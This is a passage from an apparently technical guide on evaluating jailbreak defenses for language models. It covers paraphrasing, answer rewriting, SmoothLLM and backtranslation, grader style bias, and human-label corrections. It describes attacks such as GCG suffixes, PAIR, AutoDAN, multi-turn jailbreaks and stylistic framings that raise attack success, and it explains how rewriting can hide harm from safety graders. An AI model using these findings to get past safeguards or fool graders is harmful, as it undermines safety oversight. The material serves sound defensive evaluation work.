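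Chen and colleagues used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite both answers in the same style, and self-preference fell. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. With a humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. To check the content, they plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped, but such a plot could easily miss one changed fact. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell whether the choice of rewriter or the one-sided rewriting caused the opposite results. It is safer for an evaluator to rewrite both sides with a model that isn't the grader.

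Code allows a stricter check on content. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs written by two Llama graders and kept only those that still gave the same output on every test. When the grader's own program was wrong, accuracy rose or stayed the same against all six competing models. For Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, although self-recognition barely changed. Style can evidently affect a verdict even when the grader is no worse at recognizing its own work.

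A style match can therefore remove one cause of bias and leave another more exposed. This matters for a defense when the same model rewrites and grades. Suppose the model doesn't classify "It starts with Can and ends with berra" as a leak. It will leave the sentence in when rewriting and pass it when grading. Putting both arms in the same prose won't reveal the mistake, because the model makes the same error about the content in both roles.

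### When style is part of the benefit

Matching style can also remove something that users value. Statisticians call this over-control, which means adjusting for a feature that is part of the effect. Li and colleagues point out that writing out the steps on a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then count a real improvement as smaller than it is. Arena similarly warns that a positive tone may go together with a better answer. Even after length adjustment, GPT-4's June 2023 version won 21.6% of comparisons when told to be concise and 33.8% when told to be detailed. Some of that difference may come from useful information that the concise replies left out.

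For a rewriting defense, the solution is to report comparisons with both no rewriting and the placebo. Suppose a grader prefers the placebo version of ordinary answers to the original 60% of the time, and the defended version to the original 55% of the time. The defense then improves quality over no rewriting, but the safety instruction lowers the preference rate by 5 points relative to the placebo. An operator deciding whether to install the defense needs the comparison with no rewriting, as long as readers like the new prose as much as the grader does, while a researcher studying the effect of the safety instruction needs the comparison with the placebo.

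Clearer wording can also make a harmful answer more useful. If the victim model leaks instructions in muddled half-sentences, a placebo rewrite may turn them into something an attacker can follow. A good grader should then score the placebo version as more harmful than the original answer, which makes the defense look better against the placebo than against the original. If the ASR is 40% without rewriting, 50% with the placebo and 40% with the defense, the safety instruction has prevented only the harm that the rewriter would have introduced, so installing the defense would make nobody safer.

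## Checking against human raters and computing the corrected gain

Graders can share blind spots, so people have to read some of the replies. An evaluator can then combine a few hundred human labels with the grader's verdicts on a larger set to estimate how much of a measured gain is real.

### Running the human check

The evaluator should draw replies for human labeling at random from every arm, including replies the grader passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left those out to reduce labeling, since most failed attacks end in an obvious refusal. But if a rewriter makes harmful text sound respectable, the errors it causes will mostly be harmful replies that the grader passes as safe, and labeling only the flagged replies can't find them.

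A sample can favor the informative cases without excluding the others. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had a person label 250 replies from four experimental conditions, with extra replies from just above and below the grader's cutoff for harm. The researchers then weighted the results to match the full set.

Raters should see the attacker's original request and one reply, but should not know which arm the reply came from, the grader's verdict or the hypothesis. Hiding the arm is difficult when the rewriter has a recognizable style. Placebo replies help because they look like defended replies but should still contain the harmful content. The evaluator should also present replies from all arms in random order and avoid showing a rater two versions of the same reply.

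The question for raters should be about content, such as "Does this reply give usable detail that would help someone carry out the request?" Asking which reply is better or safer overall lets tone influence the answer. A few extra labels can also show why the score fell. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used four: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. A defense that mostly makes replies incoherent is damaging the text, even if its ASR is low.

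There is some evidence that people judge quality better by comparing two documents than by scoring each against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers assessed legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their judgments matched the intended order much more closely when they picked the better of two documents (an average rank correlation of 0.91) than when they used a detailed rubric (0.15), and using the rubric took more than twice as long. Comparisons may therefore suit the quality half of an evaluation, where raters judge answers to ordinary questions. For harm, the evaluator needs to know whether a reply contains particular information, and a preference between two replies doesn't establish that.

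At least two people, screened beforehand, should label each reply independently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* required its hired labelers to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95%. Gao tested two annotators on known harmful replies, and one recognized 12 of 12 and the other 11 of 12. Someone should settle any disagreements without seeing the grader's verdicts, and ideally before anyone calculates the grader's accuracy.

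The team also has to finish adjusting the grader's instructions before the labels come in. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against even informal changes after looking at disagreements. Such changes would make the grader fit the labeled replies unusually well, so the labels would understate its errors on the rest.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

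Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. If each calls 90% of replies harmful, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect".

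Adjusting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compared Llama Guard's verdicts with those of human raters. The two agreed on 77% of replies from DeepSeek-7B and 78% of replies from a Gemini 2.5 model, but kappa was 0.15 for DeepSeek and 0.53 for Gemini. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement on the DeepSeek replies and 53% on the Gemini ones.

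Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every reply has the same true label. Gao's two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 wrapped replies, all of which turned out to be harmful. If one annotator had marked all 80 as harmful and the other had marked 75, kappa would have been zero despite 94% agreement. Gao therefore reported the raw agreement and discussed the five disputed cases. An evaluator should report both kappa and raw agreement, along with the number of replies in each category.

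Human raters need to agree with each other before their ratings can serve as a check on the grader. If two careful raters often disagree, the definition of harm is probably too vague for people to apply, and no grader can be accurate by such a definition.

### Why good agreement in one arm isn't enough

A grader's scores can be compared across arms only if it makes the same errors in each one. Evaluators often validate a grader on ordinary replies, report a high kappa and then trust its scores everywhere. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) provides a counterexample to this practice. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader to study whether giving an AI agent a memory of past tasks makes its replies less safe. A person then labeled 855 replies produced without memory and 855 produced with it.

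| | Without memory | With memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11.0 points |
| Unsafe according to the grader | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20.2 points |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 | 112 of 678 | |

Memory did make replies less safe, but the grader made the effect look nearly twice as large because its false-alarm rate was 16.5% on replies with memory and 4.5% on replies without it. Checking the grader only on replies without memory would have missed the higher rate.

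The same problem can arise when a grader relies on a cue that usually goes with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the hypothetical example of a labeled set where 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A grader that only checks for apologies would agree well with people on that set, but it would mark harmful text as safe if a rewriter put an apology before it.

A grader's errors don't always differ enough between conditions to change the conclusions. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the four conditions. Replacing the grader's verdicts with human labels would have raised the ASR by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another, but the main conclusions stayed the same. The researchers could check this only because they had human labels from every condition.

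Arawjo shows how a high kappa can accompany a false finding. Six models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 between the models' average scores and a sample of trained raters' scores. A standard test on the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). But the trained raters had scored every essay, and their full set of scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated essays on another.

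Adding more graders doesn't replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several types of request on which four safety graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

### People's own taste

Human labels also have style bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people slightly preferred longer answers in one set of human preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from another such set. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The answers also differed in content, so some of the structured ones may have been better.

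A confident tone is a more serious problem for safety labels. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively models answered and compared paid online raters with experts. The online raters trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. A rater could likewise miss the mistakes in confident but useless instructions and label them usable. A rewriter that makes text sound more hesitant would then seem to reduce harm even if it left the instructions unchanged.

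People seem less sensitive than models to some kinds of style. Bharadwaj and colleagues used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to make pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each pair. Model graders preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. People's labels for harm can also be very stable, as they were for the restyled replies that Eiras and colleagues tested.

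A human check can also expose biases in the grader that people don't share. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on programming answers from OpenAI's o1 model and from nine teaching assistants. Three researchers agreed that o1's feedback was better on average, but a model grader rated feedback from its own model even higher than they did.

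The placebo arm can test the raters as well as the grader. A placebo rewrite keeps the content, so people should find about as much harm in it as in the originals. If they find less, either the placebo lost content or the raters are reacting to the prose. The test is more sensitive when different people label the original and placebo versions of the same replies, because the content then matches item by item.

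### From labels to a corrected rate

Gao's comparison of graders shows how much correction a grader's results can need. It used 596 replies, each labeled by three people. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful, and the last two columns are derived from the same data.

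| Grader | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current frontier grader would probably miss much less. Still, one could report an ASR of 53% or 3% from the same replies.

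Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also does. This removes false alarms and works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful replies. But the product is the share of all replies that are both harmful and flagged by the grader, so, as Gao notes, it can't correct for low recall. This makes it a poor correction for a defense whose wording may hide harm from the grader.

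A better method uses errors in both directions. The evaluator has the grader score a large set of replies, and has both people and the grader score a smaller random sample. For each arm,

corrected rate = grader's mean on the large set + mean of (human − grader) on the labeled set.

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, so a missed harmful reply adds 1 to the second sum and a false alarm subtracts 1. Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected rate is right on average however bad the grader is, as long as the labeled replies are a random sample. A bad grader only makes the estimate less precise.

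Arawjo illustrates the correction with a simulated case much like a rewriting defense. A developer adds style rules that make an AI job-interview coach's feedback plainer and shorter, which improves it by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader favors long answers, so its scores show no improvement (a change of −0.08 points), even though its agreement with people had looked excellent. After correction with 15 human-scored items per version, the estimated gain is 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-scored items per version, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

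Each arm needs its own labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how sharing one correction across arms can fail, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity widened that deficit to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. That is the right direction, but the gap is about three times too large. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a grader is that poor.

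### A worked example

Suppose a team tests an answer rewriter (the numbers here are invented). The grader scores 400 replies in each arm, and people and the grader both score another 100 per arm.

| | No rewriting | Placebo | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's unsafe rate, 400 replies | 60% | 51% | 36% |
| People's unsafe rate, 100 replies | 62% | 61% | 45% |
| Unsafe replies the grader missed | 5 | 13 | 12 |
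| Safe replies the grader flagged | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kappa between people and grader | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 62% | 61% | 45% |

The headline gain is 60 − 36 = 24 points. The matched-style gain, which compares the defense with the placebo, is 51 − 36 = 15 points. Human raters found that the defense lowered the unsafe rate by 62 − 45 = 17 points.

To correct the rate without rewriting, the team adds (5 − 3) / 100, or 2 points, to the grader's 60%. To correct the rate with rewriting, it adds (12 − 3) / 100, or 9 points, to the grader's 36%. The corrected gain is 62 − 45 = 17 points. The corrected rates equal people's rates here only because the grader flags the same share of the large and small sets. In a real experiment, the corrected rates would usually differ a little from people's rates.

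The placebo column shows where the other 7 points came from. Changing only the wording lowered the grader's unsafe rate by 9 points but the human raters' rate by just 1. Adding the safety instruction lowered the grader's rate by a further 15 points and the human raters' rate by 16. The safety instruction therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement that human raters found, and the matched-style gain was much closer to that improvement than the headline gain was.

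Kappa is "almost perfect" without rewriting and "substantial" in the other two arms, so the team would not have seen from it that the headline gain is about 40% larger than the corrected one.

Two shortcuts also fail. Multiplying each rate by the grader's precision gives 57% and 33%, so the gain stays at 24 points. Applying the grader's error rates from the undefended arm to both arms makes the result worse. In that arm, the grader's sensitivity is 57/62 and its specificity is 35/38. The correction divides the 24-point gain by the sum of these minus 1, which is 0.84, and so raises the gain to 28.6 points.

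The team also needs a margin of error. With human labels alone, the variance of each rate is h(1 − h) / m, where h is people's unsafe rate and m is the number of labels. Treating the arms as independent,

variance of the gain = (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.0048.

The square root is 0.070, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±14 points. For a corrected rate, Chen, Lu and colleagues derive a variance that amounts to

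p(1 − p) / n + (e − d²) / m.

Here p is the grader's unsafe rate, n the number of replies that only the grader scored, e the share of labeled replies on which people and the grader disagree, and d the mean of (human − grader). For the two arms, this gives

no rewriting: 0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + (0.08 − 0.02²) / 100 = 0.0014

full defense: 0.36 × 0.64 / 400 + (0.15 − 0.09²) / 100 = 0.0020.

The sum is 0.0034, so the margin is about ±11 points. The corrected gain is 17 points, with an interval from 6 to 28. The headline gain has a narrower margin, ±7 points, but that margin ignores the grader's errors.

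The 400 graded replies reduced the number of human labels needed for this margin only from about 142 to 100 per arm. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's scores less weight when they predict people's labels less well. With the best weights for this example, it would narrow the margin to about ±10. But the team has to estimate those weights from the same labels, so the weights are unreliable when there are few labels.

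### What sample would settle it

The sample size depends on the question. These data already suggest that the defense works, because the interval for the corrected gain excludes zero. They don't establish that the grader exaggerated the gain. The estimated exaggeration is 7 points, but its margin is ±9, because only the 100 labeled replies per arm bear on it:

1.96 × √((0.0796 + 0.1419) / 100) = 0.092.

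The numerators are the values of e − d² for the two arms. About 175 labels per arm would reduce the margin to 7 points, but the team would still have only an even chance of detecting a 7-point exaggeration. For an 80% chance, it would need about 355 labels per arm.

To measure the gain to within 5 points, the team would need about 740 human labels per arm if it used only human labels, or about 530 labels and 2,000 replies that only the grader scores. Under the simple formula, adding labels while keeping just 400 graded replies wouldn't be enough, because those replies alone contribute a margin of almost 7 points.

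Labeling replies to the same requests in every arm would probably reduce these numbers, as long as the calculation uses per-request differences. None of these margins covers the raters' own mistakes, and extra labels from the same raters won't remove a bias they share.

### What different results support

In the table, "none" means the interval is narrow enough to rule out a gain that would matter in practice. The rewriter's refusals still need to be counted separately.

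| Grader: gain over no rewriting | Grader: gain over placebo | People: gain over no rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The defense works, and the safety instruction contributes |
| Large | Smaller | Smaller | The defense works, but the headline exaggerates it |
| Large | None | None | The gain is grader taste |
| Large | None | Large | Rewording alone probably does the work; check people's rate for the placebo |
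| Large | Large | None | Something only the defense adds, such as warnings, misleads the grader |
| None | None | Large | The grader hides a real gain |
| Any | Any | Too uncertain to tell | Collect more labels before deciding |

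## Testing prompt paraphrasing against jailbreaks

In published tests, prompt paraphrasing has stopped anywhere from nearly every attack to hardly any. The tests used different attacks, only some of which could be adapted to the defense. The grader's preferences are less of a worry than in answer rewriting, because the victim model still writes the answer. But a paraphraser can also lower the attack success rate by refusing requests, losing content or changing a request's style.

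### The first test

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against GCG, an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of gibberish to add to a harmful request. They ran the search on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and tried the strings on both of them and on Alpaca-7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each message in at most 100 tokens. The search ran without the paraphraser, so the attack couldn't adjust to it.

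| Victim model | ASR with attack | ASR with attack and paraphrasing | ASR of plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Without the last column, paraphrasing would seem to protect Vicuna well, Guanaco fairly well and Alpaca hardly at all. The plain requests give a better measure, which is how much of the attack's effect the paraphraser removed:

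share removed = (ASR with attack − ASR with attack and paraphrasing) ÷ (ASR with attack − ASR of plain requests).

This gives 100% for Vicuna and 97% for Guanaco, so paraphrasing worked about equally well on both. Guanaco's remaining 33% is mostly harmful requests it complies with even without the gibberish. For Alpaca the formula gives 8 ÷ 1, or 800%. The gibberish had added only 1 point, so removing it can't explain an 8-point fall.

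Jain and colleagues attribute the extra fall to the paraphraser's own refusals. The paraphraser may have refused as often when used with Vicuna, but Vicuna already declined 95% of plain requests, so those refusals would rarely have changed the outcome. If each figure for Alpaca comes from 100 requests, as in another experiment in the paper, the 7-point gap between 95% and 88% has a standard error of about 4 points and could be chance.

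### What the refusal list counted

According to the appendix, an attack counted as successful unless the reply contained one of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" or "Hello!". A paraphraser can affect this grade through the words it chooses, even though the rule doesn't measure writing quality. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo turned a request to hack a network and steal information into a request to "illegally obtain confidential data". Vicuna refused, but if it had complied and repeated the word "illegally", the rule would have counted the answer as a refusal because "illegally" contains "illegal".

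The rule could also make the opposite error. A victim model that receives the paraphraser's apology might give a harmless reply that contains none of the 29 phrases, and the rule would count that reply as a successful attack. The 88% for Alpaca would then understate how much the paraphraser filtered out.

One experiment avoids these problems by using a harmless stand-in for unsafe answers. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined an unsafe answer as any that contains the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word, then asked questions that invite it. GCG strings made the trained models use the word at least 96.5% of the time. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts first, the rate fell to 0.4% or less.

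A paraphraser has no safety reason to refuse a question about a color, and the rule can't misclassify an answer. The trained models also never used the word on paraphrased questions without gibberish. This is strong evidence that paraphrasing breaks GCG attacks by removing the gibberish.

### The cost to ordinary users

To measure how much paraphrasing hurts ordinary performance, Jain and colleagues paraphrased the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval. A model grader compared the tested models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. At least four things could have contributed to the drop.

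Paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma et al., 2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made narrow changes to short texts, such as swapping in synonyms or using a more formal style. People judged 64% to 92% of the paraphrases valid, depending on the model and the type of change. Most of the invalid ones broke an instruction or sounded unnatural, but synonym swaps changed the meaning in about 7% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 13% of DeepSeek's. A model has more room for such mistakes when it freely paraphrases long instructions.

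The 100-token limit could also have removed content, since it allows only about 75 words. Some of the loss came from paraphrases that answered the question instead of rewording it, which better instructions might prevent. A paraphrase may also change the length or tone of the victim model's answer, which may affect the grade. Raising the limit, counting the paraphrases that answer the question, and adding a test with rule-checked answers would help separate these causes.

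The measured loss in quality also depends on the scale. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing lowered the MT-Bench score of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 8.71 to 8.43 out of 10 and that of Vicuna-13B from 6.80 to 6.69. These losses aren't comparable with the 10% figure, though they look much smaller, because a slightly worse answer can lose an entire head-to-head comparison but may lower a rating by only a fraction of a point.

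A quality grader, like a safety grader, should be given the original request instead of the paraphrase. Suppose a player asks the quiz assistant for a hint in French and the paraphraser drops "in French". A grader given only the paraphrase would give an English hint full marks, even though the player asked for French.

*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) takes the same precaution when the attacker does the rewriting. A grader assesses each reply against the original harmful request, so a rewrite that loses the harmful intent doesn't count as a successful attack. In a test of a defense, the original should be the harmful request before the attacker altered it. Wang and colleagues define success this way, which also keeps the attacker's added text away from the grader.

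### SmoothLLM and backtranslation

Researchers often compare paraphrasing with two other defenses. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the victim model. A checking function classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies and one type of random change, GCG's attack success rate against Vicuna fell from 98% to below 1%.

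SmoothLLM contains a grader, and Robey and colleagues use the same function to define the attack success rate (ASR). If that function misses some kind of harmful reply, SmoothLLM's vote can let the reply through and the ASR won't include it. Robey and colleagues also noticed that when they changed many characters, the victim model often complained that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and several common graders wrongly count that complaint as a jailbreak.

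The changes can also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 5% of characters changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. For this reason, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed changes that preserve meaning.

In backtranslation, the method of Wang and colleagues, a second model reads the victim model's answer and infers a request that could have led to it. The inferred request is usually plain because the attacker didn't write it. If the victim model refuses this request, the user gets a standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. If the quiz assistant had named Canberra, the second model might infer "What is the answer to question seven?", which the assistant would refuse.

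Backtranslation is a filter, so it harms honest users mainly by mistakenly refusing their requests. It lowered Vicuna-13B's MT-Bench score from 6.80 to 6.34, a larger drop than with paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell less with backtranslation than with paraphrasing, from 8.71 to 8.60.

Wang and colleagues compared the three defenses on 50 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against Vicuna-13B for attacks prepared without any defense in place.

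| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds gibberish | 92% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| PAIR, in which a model rewords the prompt | 92% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| AutoDAN, which searches for more natural text | 96% | 70% | 76% | 4% |

Paraphrasing was much weaker against AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, than against GCG, whose prompts contain gibberish. But it worked well against PAIR, whose prompts are also readable, so the presence of gibberish doesn't fully predict the result. The measured success rates also depend on a threshold that favors the defense. GPT-4 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so a reply rated 9 counted as a success for the defense.

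### Recent attacks

Wang et al. and Kim et al. both found that attackers who adapt to the paraphraser recover much of their success. A low ASR against an attack prepared in advance is therefore a best case for the defense.

In a more recent comparison, Gong and colleagues tested the three prompt-side defenses and their own answer rewriter on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using 159 harmful requests and five attacks that span several messages.

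| Defense | Average ASR | Fall in ASR across the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | |
| Paraphrasing | 54.6% | 1.9 to 6.3 points |
| SmoothLLM | 55.2% | 0.8 to 8.2 points |
| Backtranslation | 44.6% | 6.4 to 20.6 points |

Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate by 3.7 points. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin is about ±4 points, so this could be chance, although the rate fell under all five attacks. Backtranslation lowered the average by 13.7 points, well outside that margin, but nearly half of the attempts still succeeded.

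These attacks revise their messages in response to the model's replies, so they can adapt to a defense, unlike the GCG strings of 2023. They also spread a harmful goal over several messages that may each look innocent. An accurate paraphrase keeps the meaning of every message, so it preserves the attack. A faithful paraphrase can also preserve an attack contained in a single message. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the paraphraser kept both the role-play and the instruction to open with an agreeable phrase, and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied.

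### When the style of a request matters

A paraphraser may also work by changing the style of a request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 requests from seven jailbreak benchmarks and removed wording such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful content. The attack success rate was higher with the full wording for 32 of 36 models. The trend was similar when they replaced GPT-4o as the grader with Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard.

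Removing the wording sometimes removed content too. A request to write a script that exploits software flaws became "Exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system", which omits the script. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment, adding six styles to 50 harmful cores. The average ASR rose by 1.5 points for the list style, 13.4 for the news story style and 28.7 for the Shakespearean style.

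The style of a request can also carry over into the answer and affect how it is graded. Eiras and colleagues found that some safety classifiers missed more harm when replies were written as stories, so the rise for news stories or Shakespearean style could be larger than the graders' scores indicate.

One explanation for the effect is the victim model's training. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists, it became more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. The same happened with poems. A paraphraser could therefore lower the attack success rate by removing a style that the victim model associates with harmless requests, or raise it by adding one. Wang and colleagues found that one fixed jailbreak text succeeded more often with paraphrasing than with no defense, but they didn't establish that style was the cause.

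*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested a paraphraser designed to remove style. GPT-4.1 rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as fearful, curious or polite. It then rewrote the styled requests in neutral language before they reached the victim model. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across 16 models, calculated from the results for each model.

| Source of requests | Original requests | Styled requests | Styled, then neutralized |
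|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |

On the first two sets, neutralizing the requests brought the ASR almost back to its original level, much as paraphrasing did for Vicuna and Guanaco. On JailbreakHub, the ASR fell to 6%, below the 32% for the original requests, so the rewriter must have done more than undo the added style. It may have removed persuasive wording from the originals, softened the requests or refused some of them.

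Panda and Rai argue that the falls are causal evidence for the effect of style rather than incidental effects of paraphrasing. But the neutralizing step changes other wording along with the style, so this comparison can't separate their effects. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, which risks a shared mistake about what counts as harmful. Two people checked the grader on 400 replies and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.94), but those replies answered the original HarmBench requests, so the check doesn't show whether the grader was equally accurate on replies to styled or neutralized requests.

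### The missing ablations

Jain and colleagues report results for the plain harmful request, the attack, and the attack with paraphrasing. The most useful missing run is the plain request with paraphrasing. Without it, we can't tell whether paraphrasing removes the attack's entire effect. On Guanaco, the paraphrased attack succeeded 33% of the time, close to the 31% for plain requests. But if paraphrased plain requests succeeded only 20% of the time because GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to paraphrase some of them, the attack would still be adding 13 points.

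They did run this condition for another defense, which splits words into unusual tokens before the victim model reads them. Vicuna's ASR on plain requests rose from 6% to 11%. Changing the form of a request can therefore weaken a model's refusals even without an attack, and a paraphraser might do the same. Kim and colleagues tested paraphrased questions without an attack and largely ruled out refusals and grader error as explanations. But they tested gibberish and a harmless word, so their result can't show how often a paraphraser refuses or softens a dangerous request.

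The test on styled requests lacks a control that paraphrases each request but keeps its style. For example, GPT-4.1 would reword a fearful request but leave it sounding fearful. If the ASR fell as far as it does with neutral wording, removing the style would not be the cause. Neutralizing the original JailbreakHub requests would also show how much of the fall to 6% is unrelated to the added styles.

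Each of these comparisons also used a single paraphraser. Wang and colleagues tested whether backtranslation depends on the choice of model by using three different models to guess the request. The ASR against Vicuna-13B stayed between 2% and 8% for all three attacks. A similar test would suit paraphrasing, with each paraphraser's refusals counted separately.

Several of these checks use only plain requests or saved paraphrases and answers, so they need no new attacks. For the multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, the first step should be to repeat the runs, because the 3.7-point fall may not be a real effect.

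## Testing answer rewriting against jailbreaks

The grader's preferences are a bigger concern with answer rewriting than with prompt paraphrasing, and guarding against them means grading different versions of the answer for two published defenses. Aligner removes harmful content from an answer, so an evaluator has to grade the edited text. D-Judge (Gong et al.) keeps the content and makes it look more harmful, so an evaluator has to grade the original text.

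### Who graded Aligner's gains

Aligner, from 2024, is a small model that reads a question and another model's answer, then copies or corrects the answer. Its developers trained it on about 50,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote roughly 43% of the corrections and hired annotators wrote 27%. The developers then had Aligner correct 11 models' answers to two sets of harmful questions, which were plain requests and not jailbreaks. GPT-4 compared each original answer with the corrected one, and annotators checked its verdicts. *Aligner* reports the result as a net preference for the corrected answers:

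net preference = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + ties).

The version with 7 billion parameters had an average net preference of 23.8% for harmlessness, and 26.9% on GPT-4's answers. These figures measure how much more often the corrected answer won than lost, however small the difference, not how much harm was reduced. If there were no ties, 26.9% would mean that the corrected answer won about 63% of comparisons.

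Style could easily have affected those verdicts. GPT-4 was told to consider tone as well as content, and to avoid ties where possible. Two refusals are equally harmless, but a grader trying to avoid ties may pick the gentler one. In one published example, Aligner expanded GPT-4's seven-word refusal to more than 90 words, adding warnings and suggestions. Aligner may also have learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly, since GPT-4 wrote so many of the corrections. The annotators weren't fully independent either, because they started from GPT-4's verdict and reasoning.

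Aligner includes a check for length bias. Corrections made GPT-4's answers 61% longer and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, but they shortened Llama 2 70B's by about a quarter. Length can't explain every gain, though it may explain some. With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, Claude 2 had the largest gains in helpfulness of all 11 models and Llama 2 70B had the smallest. Short answers also leave more room for real improvement, so this pattern doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewarded length as the grader.

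A double-blind comparison by people is stronger evidence. For harmlessness, people preferred the corrected version of GPT-4's answers by a net 25.4%, compared with 29.2% for the GPT-4 grader. For answers from Alpaca 7B, a weaker model, the figures were 62.2% and 65.3%. The gains are therefore not just a result of bias in the GPT-4 grader, but people may also prefer a warm refusal to a curt one.

One result did control for length. Adding the smallest Aligner to GPT-4 Turbo raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%. AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers, not safety, and the adjustment doesn't correct for tone.

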